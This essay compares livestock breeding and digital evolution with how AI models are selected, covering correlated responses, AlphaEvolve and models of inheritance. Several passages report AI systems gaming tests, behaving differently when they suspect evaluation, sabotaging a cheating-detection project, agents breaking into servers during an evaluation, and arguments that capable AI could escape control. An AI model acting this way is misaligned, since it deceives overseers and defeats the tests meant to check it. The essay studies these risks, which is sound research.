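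Suppose the chickens in a flock average 2,000 grams at eight weeks, and a breeder keeps only cocks and hens that average 2,300. The selection differential, S, is then 300 grams. With a heritability of 0.4, the response to selection, R, is 0.4 × 300 = 120 grams, so the next generation will average 2,120 grams. The chicks don't inherit the other 180 grams of their parents' extra weight because it came from good feed, good health or luck.

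The breeder's equation is a special case of the Price equation. The selection differential, S, equals the covariance term, and the lost 180 grams belong to the transmission term. The Price equation is an identity, but the breeder's equation also assumes that offspring keep a fixed fraction of their parents' advantage, so it can be used to make forecasts, which may be wrong.

A copied AI model passes on everything in the file, but its test score depends partly on luck, which is not copied. The reliability of the test therefore takes the place of heritability. Suppose a developer tests many variants and keeps those that score 10 points above the average. If lasting differences between the variants account for only 60 per cent of the variation in scores, the copies will score about 6 points above average on a fresh test of the same kind.

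Selection also moves traits that the breeder never measured. One gene may affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy, or genes for different traits may sit close together on a chromosome and travel together, which they call linkage. If a breeder selects on trait X, the correlated response in trait Y is

CR_Y = R_X × Cov_A(X, Y)/V_A(X)

Here R_X is the response in the selected trait, Cov_A(X, Y) is the covariance between the genetic effects on the two traits, and V_A(X) is the variance of the genetic effects on X. The fraction gives the change in Y that tends to come with each unit of genetic change in X. If genes that add 100 grams to a chicken's weight also tend to reduce a hen's laying by three eggs a year, a gain of 120 grams will reduce it by 3.6 eggs a year.

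These side effects can be good or bad. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports that pigs bred for lean growth became more fearful and excitable and more often had porcine stress syndrome, a disorder in which stress can kill the animal. The muscle changes that sped up growth also spoiled some of the meat. Selection for egg production made hens more dominant and aggressive, but selection for the body weight of young birds made poultry less aggressive, and nobody could have predicted these directions from the selected trait alone.

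### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known evidence for correlated responses comes from silver foxes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding fur-farm foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females. He bred from the animals that showed the least fear when someone reached into their cage, about the tamest 10 per cent of each generation according to *Human Social Evolution*. Within about ten generations he had foxes that sought human attention. Some also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches. Darwin had noticed these traits in domestic animals, and biologists now group them as the domestication syndrome. Since Belyaev had selected only on behaviour, the other traits looked like correlated responses.

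Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, argue that most of these traits were older than the experiment. Belyaev's foxes came from a population that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had been breeding since the 1880s, although popular accounts describe his first foxes as wild. A promoter of the fur trade sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928, and mitochondrial DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes was entirely Canadian in origin. The island's farmers had deliberately selected for white markings. Their foxes were unusually friendly, and a few had floppy ears even as adults.

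Lord and colleagues also set three conditions for calling a trait a side effect of selection for tameness. The trait should appear or spread quickly once selection begins. It should be more common in the selected animals than in unselected ones. Within the selected group, tamer individuals should be more likely to have it.

None of the foxes' reported traits meets all three conditions. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. These differences are large, but both populations were small enough that chance could have produced them. Ears that stayed floppy past three weeks of age were rare in both groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 per cent. Lord and colleagues found no data on the third condition, so the traits fail it for lack of evidence. They add that Belyaev's team knew which traits to expect and may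 have unintentionally favoured foxes that had them, which would be unconscious selection in Darwin's sense.

Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the domestication syndrome*, accepted the points about the foxes' origins but called the three conditions too restrictive. They see good evidence that domestic animals share a small core of traits, but little evidence that pleiotropy is the cause. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, replied that the only trait all domestic animals clearly share is tameness, which is part of how biologists define domestication. Skull measurements fit the earlier criticism fairly well. In *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, a preliminary study with few skulls, wild foxes differed more from both farmed groups than those groups did from each other.

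Nobody in this exchange disputes that the foxes became tamer, so the direct response to selection is much better established than the famous side effects. Lord and colleagues attribute the speed of the change to friendliness already present in the Canadian stock. They contrast it with an attempt to start from wild river otters, which Belyaev abandoned because few bred in captivity. Likewise, if a company finds that its new chatbot flatters users, the flattery may come from an earlier model and not from the latest round of selection. AI developers can check this more easily than Belyaev could, because they can keep the earlier model and retrain a copy without the suspected reward.

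### Muir's hens

Experiments on laying hens give stronger evidence of side effects, and they show that these effects depend heavily on whether the breeder measures individual hens or whole cages. Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, so a hen's genes affect her neighbours' egg counts as well as her own. Suppose a gene makes a hen lay 10 more eggs a year but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 3 fewer, so that the cage loses 14 eggs overall. The gene will spread if the breeder selects the best individual layers, but it will be removed if the breeder selects the best cages.

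William Muir of Purdue University housed hens with the same father together in cages of nine and selected or rejected each family as a group (*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*). Egg farmers usually trim hens' beaks to limit injuries, but Muir left them intact. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent in five generations, while eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. By the end, hens in shared cages died no more often than hens kept alone.

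Muir's team later compared this line with an unselected control from the same commercial stock and with a new sample of the commercial line. The new sample was taken 20 years after the first, and in that time the company had kept selecting hens for their productivity in single-bird cages.

| Line | Eggs when housed alone | Eggs in 12-bird cages | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|---|
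| Commercial line, selected in single-bird cages | Most | Fewer than the group-selected line | 89% |
| Muir's group-selected line | Second | Most | 20% |
| Unselected control | Fewest | Fewer than the group-selected line | 54% |

The commercial line's hens had no neighbours when the company measured them, so aggression neither raised nor lowered their scores. Yet the line became more dangerous to live with than the control. Genes for high production probably brought aggression with them, though chance changes over 20 years may have contributed. Writers often say instead that the best layers had won by attacking their neighbours, which can't be right for this line. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* gives that explanation and uses the hens to argue against rating scientists individually.

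The commercial line had also been selected for longer than Muir's and by a different method, so the two were not a controlled comparison. Work on Japanese quail offers a cleaner one. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines that researchers selected side by side for body weight, with limited access to food. In one line they considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and in the other they also counted its effect on its companions. Over 23 rounds, the second line gained about 0.52 grams per hatch. The first gained nothing, and deaths rose by about 0.32 per hatch.

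In AI, as in hens, breeding can spread a fault that tests miss, but only if the fault accompanies something that raises the score. The commercial line of hens is probably an example. Many AI benchmarks resemble the single-bird cage because they score one system working alone. If companies run hundreds of agents together, good solo scores are weak evidence of how those agents will treat one another.

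### High scores for the wrong reason

A test records what a system did, and two systems can do the same thing for different reasons. Researchers who ran evolution inside computers learned this long before language models existed, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects their stories. Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for how fast they moved over the ground, expecting them to evolve walking or crawling. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which gave them a high speed for as long as the test lasted. In another case, a system that evolved repairs for faulty software had to fix a program for sorting lists. The test checked whether the output was in order, and the winning repair returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

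In a third case, programs evolved to hide their replication speed from a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutant appeared, his system moved it to a separate test environment, measured its speed and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to respond to inputs that occurred only in the test by not copying themselves. After Ofria made the inputs in the two environments alike, some programs evolved to use their fast method only part of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test.

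These programs had no plans and no exposure to stories about deceitful machines. Their behaviour therefore meets Boudry's standard for Darwinian deception, in which deceptive variants outcompete honest ones over many generations because deception is heritable and advantageous. Deception was advantageous here because the test removed fast replicators while the main environment rewarded them. AI developers create a similar conflict if a safety test rejects behaviour that a performance test or the market rewards, since the most successful variant is then one that behaves differently in the two settings.

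In a later essay, Boudry argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. He is writing about models already in use. But before release, a candidate model's chances of becoming the basis for the next version depend directly on its test results.

Current models exploit tests. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's computers during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The Darwin Gödel Machine has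 also exploited its own tests.

Learning to cheat on tests can bring other traits with it, much as breeding for egg production seems to have brought aggression. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by rewarding success on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also picked up other bad behaviour that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project about detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the project in 12 per cent of cases. They had trained a single network rather than selecting among many, but raising one score still changed other traits.

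Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable weakened the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Breeders likewise find that a genetic correlation measured in one population or environment can be weaker in another.

A model's ability to recognise a test is harder to deal with, because it undermines the measurement. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across their tests. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably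 being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers added such remarks to the reasoning, and more common when they removed them. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests. It is unclear how much, because the training also taught the model to reason about rules against deception, which could have reduced covert actions whether or not the model suspected a test.

### The argument from human evolution

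Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet modern people use contraception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use this mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people want as part of their case that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

They argue, roughly, that selection on results gives a creature whatever drives happened to produce those results at the time. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to nourishing food, and sexual desire led to children. Once people were clever enough to invent artificial sweeteners and birth control, they could satisfy the drives without the results. Training also selects on results, so a model that behaves helpfully in training may have acquired some other drive that coincided with helpfulness there. They think a more capable version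 would find ways to satisfy that drive without helping anybody, and that its developers could not have predicted the drive from the training target.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope had answered an earlier version of this argument in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by selecting genomes, which set up the brain's learning rules and built-in rewards. Each person then learned from experience. AI training resembles this learning within a lifetime, because it adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. Pope also denies that a fondness for ice cream shows learning going wrong. People come to like ice cream because their brains reward them for eating it. Modern people have learned from the beginning in a world with ice cream, so they are not like ancient people moved into a new world.

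Pope is right about the level at which selection acts, and this gives developers an advantage. Evolution gets little more from each life than a count of surviving offspring, and it cannot correct the particular habit that lowered the count. A training algorithm can adjust a network after every batch of answers. But those adjustments still depend on the answers, so if two sets of internal drives would produce the same answers on every training example, the training signal will be the same for both, however directly the algorithm changes the weights.

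Developers have other advantages over evolution. No ancestral human had a concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made people want it as such. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from text before anyone trains it to be an assistant, and training can then build on them, though the model also learns the concept of an answer that a grader will like. When people began using contraception, nobody was there to notice the failure and retrain them. Developers watch for failures, but they can correct only the ones they see.

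Pope's reply applies best to a single training run. Between runs, developers choose among training recipes by looking at the models they produce, and a recipe, like a genome, contains the rules and rewards that a new learner starts with. The argument from human evolution fits this succession of recipes better, though developers, unlike evolution, can read and rewrite a recipe.

Dog breeders, like natural selection, acted on genomes and left each puppy to learn for itself. Most dogs still like people, even in city flats that no early breeder could have foreseen, so this two-stage process can hit its target. It helped that breeders chose dogs for their behaviour towards people, which was close to what they wanted, and that dogs never invented anything comparable to contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy is strongest on this last point, because capable AI systems may be able to create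 options that never came up in training.

### Breeding for intelligence

Capability is also central to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's claim that breeding AI systems for intelligence erodes human control, whereas breeding livestock did not. This oversimplifies the history of breeding. Wild foxes are good at escaping and rarely breed in captivity, and experts on the Canadian farms linked docility to fertility, so temperament mattered to the business. Selection for lean growth made some pigs more excitable, which presumably made them harder to handle. Farmers still kept control because they could build better fences and no pig could design a way through them. This supports the main point of Müller and his co-authors, that control of animals has rested on a difference in ability.

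The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further in its announcement, saying that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. The claim about ability is hard to dispute, at least if intelligence includes an understanding of people and computers. But the claim about likelihood requires a correlated response, in which systems become more inclined to escape as they become more capable.

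A correlated response requires variation in the second trait. Boudry uses chess programs to argue that no such response occurs, but if no chess program has any tendency to escape, selection for better chess has no variation in that tendency to act on. Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and say that the program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They also expect strong incentives to build systems with such awareness, because those systems will be more powerful. We therefore can't infer from chess programs what happens in a population of AI systems that vary in their awareness of themselves and their situation.

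Boudry has a broader reason for doubting the link. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include self-preservation, from the goals of software, which are limited to a task. A reader of his essay objected that AI agents now pursue goals for about an hour and that this period keeps lengthening. Boudry's distinction fits a chatbot waiting for a question quite well, but it applies less clearly to an agent that works unattended for days, since the agent must keep running to complete almost any long task.

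Controllability could also decline without any link to intelligence. Müller and colleagues say that usefulness trades off against controllability, though they give no measurements. An agent that asks permission before every purchase is easier to supervise and slower to use. If customers prefer the agent that doesn't ask, they select against controllability directly. The strength of this pressure will depend on who pays when an unsupervised agent makes an expensive mistake.

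Boudry grants that developers can probably judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and that this carries some risk. He points out that until recently all breeders worked this way, without knowing about genes. Muir's work with hens partly supports him. Muir measured hens in the kind of cage where they would live, and within a few generations most of the deaths had stopped. He did not need to find the genes for pecking. His method worked because hens don't behave better when they suspect a test. For AI models that do, a more realistic test helps only as long as they can't tell it from ordinary use.

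## Random mutation, inherited learning and deliberate change

A breeder can choose only among the variants that arise, so the supply of useful variants limits how fast selection can work. The speed also depends on how much of its gains each generation passes on. Like Farmer and Belin in 1991, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects AI systems to produce useful variants and pass on gains better than living things do. In the centre's announcement, Luc Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

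AI systems already differ from animals in that they can inherit what earlier systems learned and be changed deliberately. How much this speeds up their evolution depends on how often designed changes help and how much learning carries over to the next system.

### Mutation, recombination and gene transfer

New genetic variants begin as mutations, which are copying errors or damage in DNA. Biologists call mutations random in the sense that an organism's need for a mutation does not make that mutation more likely. Some parts of a genome still mutate more often than others.

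Most mutations have no noticeable effect or do harm. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes how researchers first showed this by relaxing natural selection on fruit flies, bacteria and yeast, letting mutations build up, and measuring how far fitness fell. Newer methods measure the effects of individual mutations. *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* reports that in dengue virus grown in human and mosquito cells, 8 to 12 per cent of variants were lethal, 25 to 28 per cent harmful and only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent beneficial. The rest were indistinguishable from neutral.

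Within a single protein, the harmful share can be higher. *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift* covers 1,957 single-letter DNA changes that alter one protein. About 67 per cent of them reduced fitness to 60 per cent of normal or less. Selection removed many of these harmful changes, and their share of the mutations fell from about 15 per cent in the third round of the experiment to 3 per cent in the seventeenth.

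Random changes in DNA do not produce equally random changes in bodies. Erden describes an experiment in which a change to the pathways that control eye development gave fruit flies fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. The flies already had a genetic programme for building eyes, and the change switched it on in a new place. Similarly, in an embryo's developing limbs, other tissues form around the bones, so a mutation that reshapes a bone doesn't require matching mutations in muscle and skin. This kind of development makes a random mutation more likely to produce a body that works.

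Sexual reproduction adds recombination, which shuffles the genes of two parents. Suppose one animal carries a mutation for better eyesight and another carries one for thicker fur. Without sex, a descendant can have both only if one of the mutations happens again in the other animal's line. If the two animals mate, their child can inherit both. But recombination also breaks up combinations that worked well.

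Bacteria can also take genes from other species, often on small rings of DNA called plasmids. A resistance gene acquired this way evolved elsewhere and already works, so it is far more likely to help the bacterium than a new mutation would be.

### Random search, merging and edits by a language model

The simplest source of variation in AI is random search. A developer might train the same network with fifty randomly chosen learning rates and keep the best model, or add small random numbers to the weights and see whether the score rises. This works fairly well for numbers, since a slightly different learning rate usually gives a slightly different model, but badly for program code, where a random change to one character usually stops the program from running.

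Merging is the nearest thing to recombination. Suppose developers have fine-tuned one base model for law and another copy of it for medicine. They can subtract the base model's weights from each, which leaves two sets of changes, and add a share of both sets back to the base:

merged weights = base + a × (law − base) + b × (medicine − base)

The numbers a and b set how much each parent contributes to the merged model. The method works best when the parents share a recent ancestor. Two networks trained from different random starting weights can store the same ability in different places, so averaging their weights often loses it. Distantly related animals can't interbreed, for a loosely similar reason. Unlike an animal, a merged model can have ten parents, and developers can try many values of a and b before choosing which to keep.

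AlphaEvolve, a system built by Google DeepMind, gets its variation from a language model that reads a program and suggests a change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any candidate program one or more scores. The system then repeats six steps:

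1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and instructions for improving the parent.
3. The language model replies with an edit, in the form of passages to find and passages to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent, which produces a child program.
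5. It runs the child and scores it. The user can put easy tests first, so that a poor program never reaches the expensive ones.
6. It stores promising children in the database with their scores, and any of them may later become a parent.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, partly by borrowing from methods that divide a population into separate islands. Only the programs evolve, and the language model stays the same throughout. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with methods that train the model's weights on the problem at hand.

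AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. It found this by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods. Novikov and colleagues show a set of changes to that program that built up over 15 mutations and altered its starting values, measure of error and settings. In several of these edits, the language model added random noise to help the program explore.

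AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from small language models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands from large ones. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction comes from better edits, but a reduction is what one would expect if stronger models suggest useful changes more often. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger language models.

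### How often designed edits help

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied the evolutionary process rather than comparing final scores. They recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 tasks from mathematics and programming contests. Each run had 100 rounds, and they saved every program and its parent.

In a typical run of 100 rounds, the winning program was only four edits away from the starting program on the contest problems and six on the mathematical ones. Most of the other rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. About 30 per cent of the added lines were exact copies of lines that earlier edits had deleted from the same lineage, and this share kept rising during almost every run.

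The language models most often adjusted a number, but edits that changed a program's structure or made it more efficient were more likely to raise the score, with odds about 1.6 times as high as for other edits. The odds were 3.6 times as high for edits that brought in outside software. That figure is uncertain because there were only 104 such edits, and because the language model that sorted edits into types did not agree well with human judges on this type.

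Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 edits that had set a new best score and gave a language model the prompt behind each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the median replay reached 76 per cent of the original score. Much of the improvement therefore came from the prompt's contents rather than chance. A breeder, by contrast, can't produce more mutations like a rare one by recreating the conditions in which it appeared.

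They also tested whether the later rounds achieved more than tuning. They took a program from the middle of a mathematical run and used an ordinary optimisation routine to adjust only its numbers. After 24 trials, the routine matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases. So language models often produce helpful edits, but also many unhelpful ones, and simpler methods can do some of the same work.

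Language models also bring in ideas from outside the population. In Google's announcement *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), a university laboratory reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age with no prior knowledge of the literature. But the language model had very probably been trained on that literature, so it may have reproduced the formula from its training data. If so, the edit was closer to gene transfer than to mutation, since it inserted a solution that somebody else had already found.

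People still have to define what counts as better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as AlphaEvolve's fitness function and says the user typically provides it. Writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

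### Why animals seldom inherit learning

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals pass on traits they acquire through use, so a giraffe that stretches for high leaves would have longer-necked young. Many nineteenth-century naturalists, including Darwin, agreed. In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann cut the tails off several generations of mice and found that their young still grew full tails. This was a weak test of Lamarck's idea, because an amputation is not a trait acquired through use. But Weismann also had another reason to doubt the idea, which is that in most animals, eggs and sperm come from a line of cells that separates early from the rest of the body.

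When a dog learns to open a gate, the connections between cells in its brain change. No known process turns those changes into matching changes in the DNA of its eggs or sperm. The genome also has no obvious place to store such a memory, since it encodes the processes that build a brain, not the finished wiring. Some chemical marks that affect gene activity pass from parent to offspring, but nobody has shown that they can carry anything like the knowledge of how to open a gate.

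Inheriting every acquired trait could also be a disadvantage. Injuries, bad habits and the effects of old age are acquired too, and a habit that served a parent well may be useless after conditions change. Offspring are protected from these problems because they start life without their parents' acquired traits, whereas AI systems that inherit what earlier ones learned also inherit their mistakes.

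Animals pass on some learning by example. Young songbirds copy the songs of adults, and people teach their children and write books. But each chick or child has to do the learning itself.

Learning can also guide genetic evolution even when what an organism learns never enters its genes. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple computer model of it in 1987. Their organisms had 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million possible combinations brought any benefit. Genes fixed some switches and left others open, and each organism could try up to 1,000 combinations of its open switches during its life.

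If genes fix all 20 switches, natural selection has almost no differences in success to act on, because an organism with 19 correct switches does no better than one with none. But an organism whose genes set ten switches correctly and leave ten to learning has only 1,024 combinations to try, so it has a good chance of finding the right one. With twelve set correctly, it has only 256 to try, so it will usually succeed sooner and leave more offspring. The correct genes therefore spread, although no organism passes on the settings it learned.

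AI developers produce a Baldwin effect when they train many models from scratch and keep the recipe whose models learn best. The next model inherits that recipe but none of the earlier models' knowledge.

### How AI systems pass learning on

Copied weights carry over what a model has learned, so AI inheritance can be Lamarckian. This inheritance is not always complete, because further training can overwrite old learning. Erden explains that training a network on a new task adjusts its weights to suit that task, and nothing in the procedure preserves performance on earlier ones. A common remedy is to mix in examples from the old tasks. This works, but developers have to store and retrain on more examples as the number of tasks grows.

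In distillation, developers train a new model, the student, on the outputs of an older one, the teacher. The two can differ in size or design, so learning can pass between networks that could not share weights. The student's learning depends on which questions the developers ask the teacher. An ability that never appears in the answers may be lost, although some traits pass on even when a reader would see no sign of them there. Distillation resembles teaching more than genetic inheritance, but the teacher can answer millions of questions, far more than a human teacher could.

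An AI lineage can pass on results as well as weights. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to improve a program that searches for better bounds on omega, a number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. Each candidate program took about five hours to run on one graphics processor. Results were better when every child program started from the best solution its parent had found, so that it inherited that solution as well as its parent's code.

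Inheriting solutions makes it harder to tell how good a child program is, because it may score well mainly on the strength of the solution its parent passed on. Novikov and colleagues found that when programs inherited solutions, early programs were good at making large gains from poor starting points, and later ones were good at refining solutions that were nearly perfect. A later program might do badly without an inherited solution.

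### Haldane's cost of selection

The breeder's equation predicts how far one round of selection will move a trait. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how often a population can replace an old gene with a better one. For the new gene to take over, individuals without it have to die early or have fewer young, and the population shrinks if it loses too many. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) describes his argument and others' corrections to it.

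Suppose a fraction p of a population of N individuals has the better gene, and that the others have an extra chance s of dying because they lack it. Selection then costs s(1 − p)N deaths in each generation. The gene's share rises by about sp(1 − p) per generation, so the total cost of its spread is

N ∫ dp/p = N ln(1/p₀)

where p₀ is the share it started with. The strength of selection, s, cancels out. Weak selection kills fewer individuals in each generation but takes more generations to finish. If one individual in 10,000 has the gene at the start, the cost is 9.2 times the size of the population. It is about twice that in a typical case for organisms with two copies of each gene. Haldane settled on 20 to 30 times the population for natural conditions. He also guessed that selection could account for about 10 per cent of deaths over the long run, so a population could replace one gene every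 300 generations or so.

Later geneticists found this too pessimistic. In the second half of his argument, Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every improvement at once, and no such individual is likely to exist. Warren Ewens corrected this and got a gap of about 20 generations between replacements. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein started instead from k, the number of offspring each adult can produce, after deaths unrelated to selection. The shortest gap is then ln(1/p₀)/ln(k). With Haldane's figures, k is 1.1 and the gap is 97 generations.

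Matheson and colleagues tested the 10 per cent figure with data on 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, in eight growing conditions. In all eight, much more than 10 per cent of the deaths contributed to selection. The plants grew in experimental plots, not in the wild, but the result shows that Haldane's guess is not a universal law. Matheson and colleagues conclude that there is no general speed limit, because the limit depends on whether selection acts before or after crowding kills part of the population.

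A developer can make as many copies of a model as the available computers will hold. If one model can be copied 10,000 times, a variant that starts as one in 10,000 can take over in a single generation. Discarding the other 9,999 takes almost no effort, but the developer first has to produce and test them. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. The number of tests a developer can run therefore limits selection in AI much as the number of spare offspring does in nature.

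### Lo and Zhao's model

Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of evolution in one mathematical model. Imagine a plant whose seeds sprout either early or late. In a mild spring only the early seedlings survive, and in a harsh spring only the late ones do. A fraction f of the seeds sprouts early, and each spring is mild with probability p. If every seed sprouted early, the first harsh spring would wipe out the lineage. In the long run, the lineage grows fastest when f equals p, so if 60 per cent of springs are mild, 60 per cent of the seeds should sprout early.

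Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by using any other fraction its growth regret:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In their example, a change in climate raises the best fraction from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage that stays at 0.4 has a regret of 0.081, using natural logarithms, so it grows about 8 per cent less per generation than a lineage at 0.6. Near the best fraction, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts regret to about a quarter.

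When the climate changes, one plant in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best fraction, and the others are at 0.4. Lo and Zhao then measure how fast regret falls in the whole population under three sets of rules.

- Under **Darwinian evolution**, neither lineage changes its behaviour. The population improves only because the better lineage outgrows the other.
- Under **Lamarckian evolution**, the worse lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring start from there. The value of λ reflects both how much an individual can learn and how much of it reaches the offspring.
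- Under **agent-directed evolution**, the worse lineage also creates n variants of itself in each generation. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

The example sets λ at 0.1, ρ at 0.5 and n at 1.

| | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Value in the example | Generations until regret falls to 10% | Generations until regret falls to 1% |
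|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.16 | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ) | 0.82 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

Regret eventually falls by about 15 per cent per generation at a rate of 0.16, and by about 56 per cent at a rate of 0.82. Here Δ is the better lineage's growth advantage, given above as 0.081, and Gₙ(ρ) is the average gain, on a logarithmic scale, from the best of n variants. The factors of 2 appear because regret depends on the square of the error.

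The Darwinian and Lamarckian rates are close, but Darwinian evolution takes more than six times as long to reach 1 per cent because the better lineage starts out rare. Selection raises the ratio of better plants to worse ones by about 8 per cent per generation, so the better lineage needs ln(10,000)/0.081, or about 114 generations, to reach half of the population. If it began a hundred times rarer, it would need another 57. The same logarithm appears in Haldane's cost. Lamarckian evolution avoids this delay because the common lineage improves itself.

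Learning speeds up adaptation only if there is enough of it. With λ at 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reach 1 per cent, compared with 145 without learning. Slow learning gradually removes the better lineage's advantage before that lineage can spread, so selection weakens and nearly all the adaptation has to come from learning. An AI lineage that passes on only a little of what it learns could likewise adapt more slowly than one that passes on nothing it learns.

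Each extra variant per generation helps less than the last. The population reaches 1 per cent regret in 6.2 generations with one variant per generation, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. The gain has a ceiling because no variant can close more than half of the gap. If a variant could close all of it (ρ = 1), Gₙ would equal 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit but very slowly.

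Because variants cost money to make and test, Lo and Zhao also calculate how many are worth making. If each one costs 5 per cent as much as a generation's learning, the cheapest choice is nine variants when ρ is 1, five when it is 0.5, three when it is 0.2 and none when it is 0.005. A developer who wants to save money should therefore search less on the hardest problems, while one who cares only about speed should run as many variants as possible. Lo and Zhao see OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of the second approach. The company announced a proposed solution to the problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, in September 2026.

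### How much of the ranking is built in

The ranking of the three mechanisms follows partly from how Lo and Zhao set up their model. They leave out mutation, as they say in a footnote, so the Darwinian population can never produce a new behaviour. If no plant already had the best fraction when the climate changed, the population would never adapt. Real organisms do produce new variants, including partial improvements that can spread before better ones appear. But few real populations already contain the best response to every change in the climate. The figure of 145 generations is therefore not an estimate of how fast living things evolve.

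The model favours agent-directed evolution because every variant moves towards the best behaviour, and chance affects only how far. The search term 2Gₙ(ρ) can't be negative, so agent-directed evolution beats Lamarckian evolution whatever the parameter values. But the edits that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded often brought no improvement, and some restored code that an earlier edit had removed.

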